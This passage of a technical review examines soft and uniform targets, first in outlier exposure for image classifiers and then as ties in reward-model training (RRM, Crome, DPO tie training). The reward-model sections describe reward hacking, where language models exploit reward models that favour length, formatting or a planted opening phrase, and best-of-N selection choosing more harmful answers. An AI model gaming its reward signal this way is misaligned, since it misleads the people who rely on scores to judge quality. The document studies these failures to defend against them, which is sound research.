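The class with the larger logit also has the larger probability, so a small enough step always shrinks the gap between the two logits. On the empty dune in the first section, one step of size 1 reduced the gap between "camel" and the other classes from 2 to about 1.32.

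Wan and colleagues argue that too much shrinkage makes outliers harder to detect. They derive an upper bound on the difference in average confidence between labelled images and outliers, but the bound includes a remainder whose size they don't determine. The terms that depend on outliers take their best possible values when every outlier receives an exactly uniform prediction. The bound therefore doesn't favour partial shrinkage even without the remainder, and the evidence for softer targets comes only from the experiments.

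Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE) uses a softened copy of the network's own prediction as the target. It divides the logits by a temperature T of at least 1 before applying softmax. For the dune's logits of (2, 0, 0), a temperature of 2 gives a target of about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) instead of the uniform (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), which reduces the gradient on the camel logit from 0.45 to 0.21. The network learns T during training, with an additional term that pushes the softened predictions towards uniform.

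AOE mainly slows the flattening of predictions on outliers. After every step, it recalculates the target as a softened copy of the model's current prediction. For any fixed temperature above 1, only a uniform prediction equals its own softened copy, so repeated steps on an outlier alone would still end at equal probabilities. In practice, the labelled images counteract the flattening, and training stops after a limited number of epochs.

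The table gives the percentage of outliers wrongly accepted, both for test collections that resemble the labelled data and for those that don't. It includes a control in which Wan and colleagues gave outliers random soft targets.

| Labelled data and test outliers | Uniform targets | Random soft targets | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar | 19.8 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10, dissimilar | 13.1 | 14.0 | 10.6 |
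| CIFAR-100, similar | 30.7 | 30.4 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100, dissimilar | 54.8 | 50.2 | 46.1 |

AOE did best in every row. It also reduced the error on ImageNet-200, from 52.6% to 50.8% for similar outliers and from 35.2% to 33.1% for dissimilar ones. But in the row with the largest gain, random targets produced about half that gain, even though they contain no information about which class an outlier resembles. That fraction is uncertain because results with random targets varied by about four points between runs, but preserving resemblances may not be the only reason AOE works.

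On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, AOE's accuracy was 94.79%, compared with 94.63% for uniform targets and 95.06% for standard training. On ImageNet-200, AOE reached 86.49%, compared with 85.78% for uniform targets and 86.37% for standard training. Wan and colleagues did not test noisy or shifted images. Softer targets might reduce the accuracy loss on those images because they change the predictions more slowly, but this is a guess.

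AOE has a similar drawback to DUL for removing undesirable features. It preserves any resemblance the network already detects, whether it comes from the wheels that a school bus shares with a truck or the sand that an empty dune shares with pictures of camels. The network's predictions don't show which resemblances are useful.

### Unequal class frequencies

Uniform targets give every class the same probability, which may be wrong when some classes are much more common than others. Suppose 90% of the labelled pictures show cows and 10% show camels. If a labelled picture contains no information about its class, the best prediction is 0.9 for "cow" and 0.1 for "camel". Training on such a picture with a uniform target lowers the cow score and raises the camel score. In a network whose predictions all share the same constant terms, this could raise accuracy on camels or lower accuracy on cows.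 A target equal to the class frequencies would avoid this change in scores.

Rare classes also make detection harder, because a network's predictions for them tend to be uncertain and their images can look like outliers. *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2024) replaces the uniform target with several extra classes for outliers and lets the network select among them. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, it wrongly accepted 28.8% of outliers on average, compared with 34.7% for outlier exposure.

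However, they also pasted objects from rare classes onto outlier pictures, combined three classifiers and fine-tuned the final layers. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss the uniform target caused. The pasting resembles background swapping, so it might reduce reliance on backgrounds by itself. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) notes that on unbalanced data, an outlier objective can improve a detection score without giving the features a cleaner geometry.

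Milder imbalance seems to do little harm. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to recognise healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases, with each class making up 8% to 31% of the data. Fine-tuning with uniform targets at a low learning rate left the average accuracy per class almost unchanged, at 93.6% compared with 93.4%. The share of flower photographs that the detector wrongly accepted fell from 100% to 84.7%. Shah did not measure accuracy on shifted leaf images.

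### Why OAT's results look different

Lee and colleagues had reported that outliers improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness, which seems to contradict these losses. Their CIFAR-10 experiments differed from the later ones in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images | TIN-597 | Downsampled ImageNet or TIN-597 |
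| Labelled images | 2,500 or all | All | All |
| Use of outliers | Throughout training | Throughout training | Fine-tuning only |
| Outliers per labelled image in each step | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight on outliers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test images | Ordinary or under attack | Ordinary, corrupted or from other sources | Ordinary or corrupted |

Differences in the test images explain much of the contradiction. Lee and colleagues measured robustness only under deliberate attack, and their gains came with adversarial training, which neither of the later studies used. Resistance to attacks also differs from resistance to random noise, so one can improve while the other gets worse.

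The studies disagree slightly about accuracy on ordinary images. With all the labels, OAT gained 0.74 points on CIFAR-10, while Zhang and colleagues lost between 0.07 and 0.17 points with uniform targets. The choice of outliers may explain the difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues gained 0.9 points with Tiny Images but lost 0.1 with OpenImages. The pattern isn't perfect, since Park and colleagues' OAT network gained 0.39 points with LSUN scenes.

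The same difference might affect accuracy under noise. Images in Tiny Images, OAT's main outlier set, have the same size and origin as CIFAR-10 images, so a network can't easily tell the two apart by how they were processed. If that shortcut causes the drop in accuracy, training on Tiny Images should cause a smaller drop. Nobody has reported testing this, though it would only require running an OAT network on CIFAR-10-C.

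The training schedule is a less likely explanation, because Li and colleagues found a drop in accuracy when training from scratch and Zhang and colleagues found one after fine-tuning. Using two outliers for each labelled image might make the drop worse, and feature entanglement could also contribute, but neither group varied the ratio or measured entanglement.

The number of labels could matter more. OAT's largest gain in ordinary training came with 2,500 labelled images. Both later studies used the full training set, which leaves fewer accidental correlations to suppress. With few labels, the benefit might outweigh the loss on noisy images, but no experiment has measured both.

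## Reward models trained to call irrelevant differences a tie

Researchers have also used uniform targets in training language models, where the labelled examples are pairs of answers instead of pictures. A reward model is a program that scores an answer to a question. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question, each labelled with the answer that a person or another model preferred. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly, or, without further training, have it write N answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection).

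The usual reward model turns the scores of two answers, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

P(first answer is better) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

As before, σ is the two-class softmax. The loss on a labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred answer is better.

### Why reward models favour long answers

Any property that is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones can help lower this loss. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, used 700,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time. They point out that if it were longer 80% of the time, a reward model could be right 80% of the time just by picking the longer answer. Bold type, bullet points and stock opening phrases can mislead a reward model in the same way.

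A language model trained against such a reward model tends to exploit the mistake, a form of reward hacking, because writing a longer answer is easier than writing a better one. Best-of-N selection has the same problem. When Liu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to pick the best of eight answers, the chosen answers averaged 3,072 characters. With their own reward model, RRM, the average was 1,770.

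### A tie as a uniform target with two classes

If two answers differ only in length, neither is better, and the correct label is a tie. The target is then one half for "the first is better" and one half for "the second is better", which is a uniform target with K = 2:

tie loss = −½ log σ(r₁ − r₂) − ½ log σ(r₂ − r₁)

Suppose the first answer scores 2 points more than the second. The two probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, their negative logarithms are 0.13 and 2.13, and the loss is their average, 1.13. The minimum loss is log 2, or about 0.69, reached when the scores are equal. The gradient on the difference is σ(2) − 0.5, or about 0.38. A gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the two scores, would lower the first and raise the second by 0.38 each, narrowing the gap from 2 to about 1.24.

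One advantage of ties over image outliers is that a tie can contain the desirable feature without reducing its weight, as long as both answers have it to the same degree. Suppose a reward model's score is 2 × length + 2 × accuracy, and a tie pairs a long answer with a short one, both fully accurate. The gradient on each weight is 0.38 times the difference between the answers in that feature, which is 1 for length and 0 for accuracy, so only the weight on length falls. When an outlier image contained an intact duck, the classifier lost weight on the duck's bill as well as on the water.

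*TODO* (2024) makes a tie a third possible outcome, somewhat like the background class for images, instead of splitting the target between the other two.

### RRM: ties between answers to other questions

RRM makes its ties by shuffling existing data. For each question, Liu and colleagues take the two original answers and add two pairs of answers written for other questions. Six answers make 15 possible pairs, which they label as follows:

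- The original pair keeps its label.
- Eight pairs set an answer to the question against an answer to another question. The on-topic answer wins, even if it was the rejected one in the original pair.
- Six pairs contain only answers to other questions. These are ties.

Most of the added pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues took a random half and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was wrong by at least 0.2. They kept a tie, whose target is 0.5, only if the model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.7. Together with the original pairs, these made 2.4 million training examples.

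The labels come from a causal argument. A preference may depend on how well an answer meets the question, or on "artifacts" such as length, which depend only on the answers. Ordinary pairs cannot always separate the two causes. For example, if quality and length were perfectly correlated, either would explain the labels equally well. Shuffling answers between questions breaks the correlation, because a long answer about tax law does not answer a question about camels.

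Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the added pairs remove the causal link from artifacts to preferences. The proof shows only that such a link would contradict the labels of the added pairs, not that a network trained on them will ignore length. By the same reasoning as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' theorem, a reward model could learn to detect off-topic answers, label the added pairs correctly, and still favour the longer answer whenever both are on topic.

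Training on the added pairs reduced the preference for longer answers. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers, then trained a language model on those picks with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. They also tested ODIN, an earlier method built specifically to separate length from quality. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's, adjusted here for length, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

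| Reward model | AlpacaEval-2 win rate (%) | MT-Bench score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46 | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.29 | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.49 | 8.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73 | 8.44 | 1,722 |

RRM did about as well as the method that targets a named feature, but the ties contributed little. Removing them lowered the win rate by less than a point, raised the MT-Bench score slightly and left the average length the same. Almost all the improvement came from the pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one, which have a definite winner and so do not use a uniform target.

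Liu and colleagues also tested RRM on a planted spurious feature, which the OAT and TAUFE studies did not do. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, then added it to new answers at random. In best-of-N selection, RRM was less likely than the ordinary reward model to favour answers with the phrase. They did not report this test for RRM trained without the ties, so the result doesn't show whether the ties helped.

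### Crome: rewritten answers and three kinds of tie

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, which adds both ties and pairs that differ in quality to the training data. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose language model, lists five qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and completeness, then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. In one example, it degraded an answer by replacing the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat with a claim that they make the sky brighter. The reward model is trained to prefer the better version, which should keep it sensitive to real differences.

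Srivastava and colleagues tried three ways of making ties:

| Tie | How they make it | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant question | Attach two existing answers to an unrelated question | Neither answer has any |
| Aligned content | Rewrite the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one, but keep its style | Roughly equal |
| Paraphrase | Reword an answer | Roughly equal |

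Crome's main version uses irrelevant questions, so its ties resemble RRM's. These ties can include the rewritten answers, whose style may have changed along with their content. For example, a degraded answer is often shorter, and the tie discourages the reward model from penalizing shortness itself.

Ties with irrelevant questions are the text equivalent of an empty lake, because they keep the style and remove whatever would make one answer better. Srivastava and colleagues say these ties teach a reward model that has learned to favour bullet points to reward them "only if the content of the answer is relevant". The weakness is the same as with the empty lake, since a reward model that followed this rule would still favour bullet points in every on-topic answer, which is where reward hacking happens.

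Ties between paraphrases, or between answers with aligned content, have no close equivalent among the image outliers. They are more like two pictures of the same duck on different backgrounds, labeled as equally good examples of a duck. A reward model can't predict these ties by detecting off-topic answers. In theory it could still use length when the content differs, but it would have to stop abruptly when the content became equal.

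#### The combined loss

Crome adds the two kinds of loss together:

loss = [sum of −log σ(r_better − r_worse) over pairs with a winner] + λ × [sum of tie losses over ties]

Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1. The minus sign before λ in their printed formula is almost certainly a misprint, because the tie loss inside the brackets is already positive and they describe the term as bringing the score difference close to zero. With the minus sign, a tie would contribute −0.69 to the total loss at a difference of 0 and −1.13 at a difference of 2, so training would push the scores of tied answers further and further apart.

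#### Results with and without ties

The table gives accuracy in per cent for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized language model. "Pairwise" models take both answers as input and predict which is better, while "separate" models score each answer alone. The training data comes from UltraFeedback. RewardBench is a standard set of answer pairs, and reWordBench alters those pairs with typos, paraphrases, irrelevant text and other changes meant to preserve their meaning.

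| Benchmark and type of model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, pairwise | 74.55 | 75.20 | 74.02 |
| UltraFeedback, separate | 74.60 | 74.75 | 74.00 |
| RewardBench, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| RewardBench, separate | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |
| reWordBench, pairwise | 59.97 | 64.68 | 72.71 |
| reWordBench, separate | 61.48 | 65.69 | 69.81 |

Crome was slightly less accurate than the other models on familiar data but more accurate on both outside benchmarks. On RewardBench, its largest gains in pairwise accuracy over RRM were in safety (from 74.70% to 87.14%) and reasoning (from 87.27% to 94.39%). RRM's separate model did better on difficult chat questions, with 69.15% against 65.83%.

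Some of Crome's advantage may come from Gemini's ability to identify what makes a good answer. When Srivastava and colleagues used a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, for the rewriting, the pairwise model scored 85.15% on RewardBench, and its lead over RRM was about half as large as with Gemini.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, a 2026 follow-up, classes RRM as a method that weakens the influence of spurious attributes and Crome as one that strengthens the influence of relevant ones. But ties matter in Crome too. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a version with the rewritten pairs but no ties, it did worse on average than every version with ties. Ties based on irrelevant questions worked best on RewardBench, and ties based on aligned content worked best on reWordBench. The second result makes sense, because reWordBench mostly tests whether a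 reward model can ignore a change of wording when the content stays the same.

This is better evidence for ties than RRM's, where removing the ties changed almost nothing. The results differ possibly because Crome's rewriting introduces new correlations between style and quality, which the ties correct. The ties also add training data, and the study has no control that adds the same number of pairs with a winner. Crome's main theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns the rewritten pairs and assumes that rewriting leaves spurious attributes unchanged, in which case those pairs would need no correction.

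Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether choosing from more answers exploits flaws in the reward models. They gave Gemma-2-9B harmful requests, picked the best of N answers with each pairwise reward model, and measured the share of chosen answers that were harmful. With the ordinary reward model, this share rose from 32.8% at N = 2 to 42.1% at N = 32. With Crome it rose less, from 32.2% to 39.4%.

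### Ties when the correlation is reversed

Neither RRM nor Crome was tested on data in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) ran this test on DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. In DPO, the language model serves as its own reward model, and an answer's implicit score depends on how much more probable training has made it.

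They first prove that a linear model generally gives spurious features some weight even with unlimited data. This can happen because preferred answers have more of the feature on average, or because the feature correlates with a desirable one and receives part of its weight. More data of the same kind would not help because it would contain the same correlations.

Tie training adds pairs of answers with equal content but different spurious features, and chooses the "winner" at random. On average, this gives the same loss as a target of one half. For small differences in score, the tie loss is approximately log 2 + (r₁ − r₂)²/8. The scores of tied answers differ only because of spurious features, so the loss penalizes the square of those features' contribution to the difference and does not penalize the rest of the score.

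In the simplest case, the theory gives a limit on how much of the spurious weight remains:

new weight / old weight ≤ αv / (αv + (1 − α)t)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, v is the average squared difference in each spurious feature between the two answers in an ordinary pair, and t is the same average for ties. If ties make up 30% of the data and t is five times v, the limit is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 0.32. The proof assumes a linear model and small differences in score.

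To test tie training on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better. Building age, lobby size and number of employees did not, but they correlated with the right choice in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
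|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| With ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

Ties greatly reduced the model's reliance on the spurious features without lowering its accuracy on familiar data. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, describes a control that used the same amount of extra data but made ties between hotels that differed little in their spurious features. These ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to only 77%. Similarly, shuffling every pixel in ASCOOD's outliers destroyed the lake and made the outliers much less effective.

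This is the most direct evidence that a uniform target can suppress a known spurious feature. However, the experimenters knew which features were spurious and built the ties around them, which is close to naming the feature in advance. To avoid this, the post suggests having annotators mark answers as equally good, or having a language model change an answer in many ways without changing its quality. Either method could produce ties between answers that differ in features nobody has thought of. Moya and colleagues have not yet tested tie training on real cases of excessive length or flattery.

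### Entanglement and lost sensitivity in reward models

None of these studies measured whether desirable and undesirable features share directions in a reward model's activations, so they did not test for the feature entanglement that Park and colleagues described. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) addresses the problem inside the network, as TAUFE did for images. Its method tries to split the representation of each answer into factors that determine the answer's quality and factors that do not, such as length, and to base the reward only on the first group.

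There is better evidence of a related problem, in which correcting the bias from one spurious feature worsens the bias from another. Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 2 and bullet points a weight of −1, and it is trained to score a long answer with bullet points the same as a short one without them. The long answer starts 1 point ahead. Training narrows the gap by lowering both weights, which reduces the bias towards length but increases the bias against bullet points. If most answers differ more in their use of bullet points than in length, the total influence of spurious features can rise.

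In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the effect of each tie in a linear model and confirmed that some ties increase reliance on spurious features. They then looked for a way to choose better ties with little computation. Under simplifying assumptions, the best ties are those on which the trained model's scores differ most, because a tie with equal scores has no gradient. RRM and Crome already do something similar when they discard ties whose two responses an ordinary reward model scores nearly equally.

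In a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, safe answers usually had more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. Selection raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%, but the model still made many mistakes, even though the experimenters had built every tie to differ in emojis.

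Evidence is mixed on whether this training makes reward models less sensitive to real differences. In Liu and colleagues' tests, RRM raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. They suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding. The added pairs may also have taught the model to favor relevance over correctness, since they rank even a wrong answer to the question above any answer to a different question. Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on different data and found a small gain in reasoning, so the loss may depend on the data. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), where answers with an unwanted bias were also better, RRM slowed both the growth of the bias and the improvement in quality.

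Outlier exposure made image classifiers worse at recognising noisy pictures, but Crome, a reward model trained with ties, was much more accurate than an ordinary reward model on the altered inputs in reWordBench. One likely reason is that both answers in a tie are ordinary answers, so the reward model has less opportunity to learn that typos or odd formatting mark an outlier.

Labeling a pair a tie can still make the model less sensitive to a useful feature if one answer is actually better. In the example with weights of 2 on length and accuracy, suppose the longer answer is also more accurate by 0.2. The score difference is then 2.4, and the gradient is about 0.42 on the length weight and 0.08 on the accuracy weight. The accuracy weight therefore falls a fifth as fast as the length weight, and training on the ordinary pairs has to restore what it loses.

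Whether two answers are equally good also depends on who is judging. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that a hurried judge may label answers by how good they look, while a more careful judge still makes some of the same mistakes. The reply conceded that ties chosen by the careful judge can reduce the errors that only the hurried judge makes, but can't correct errors that both make.
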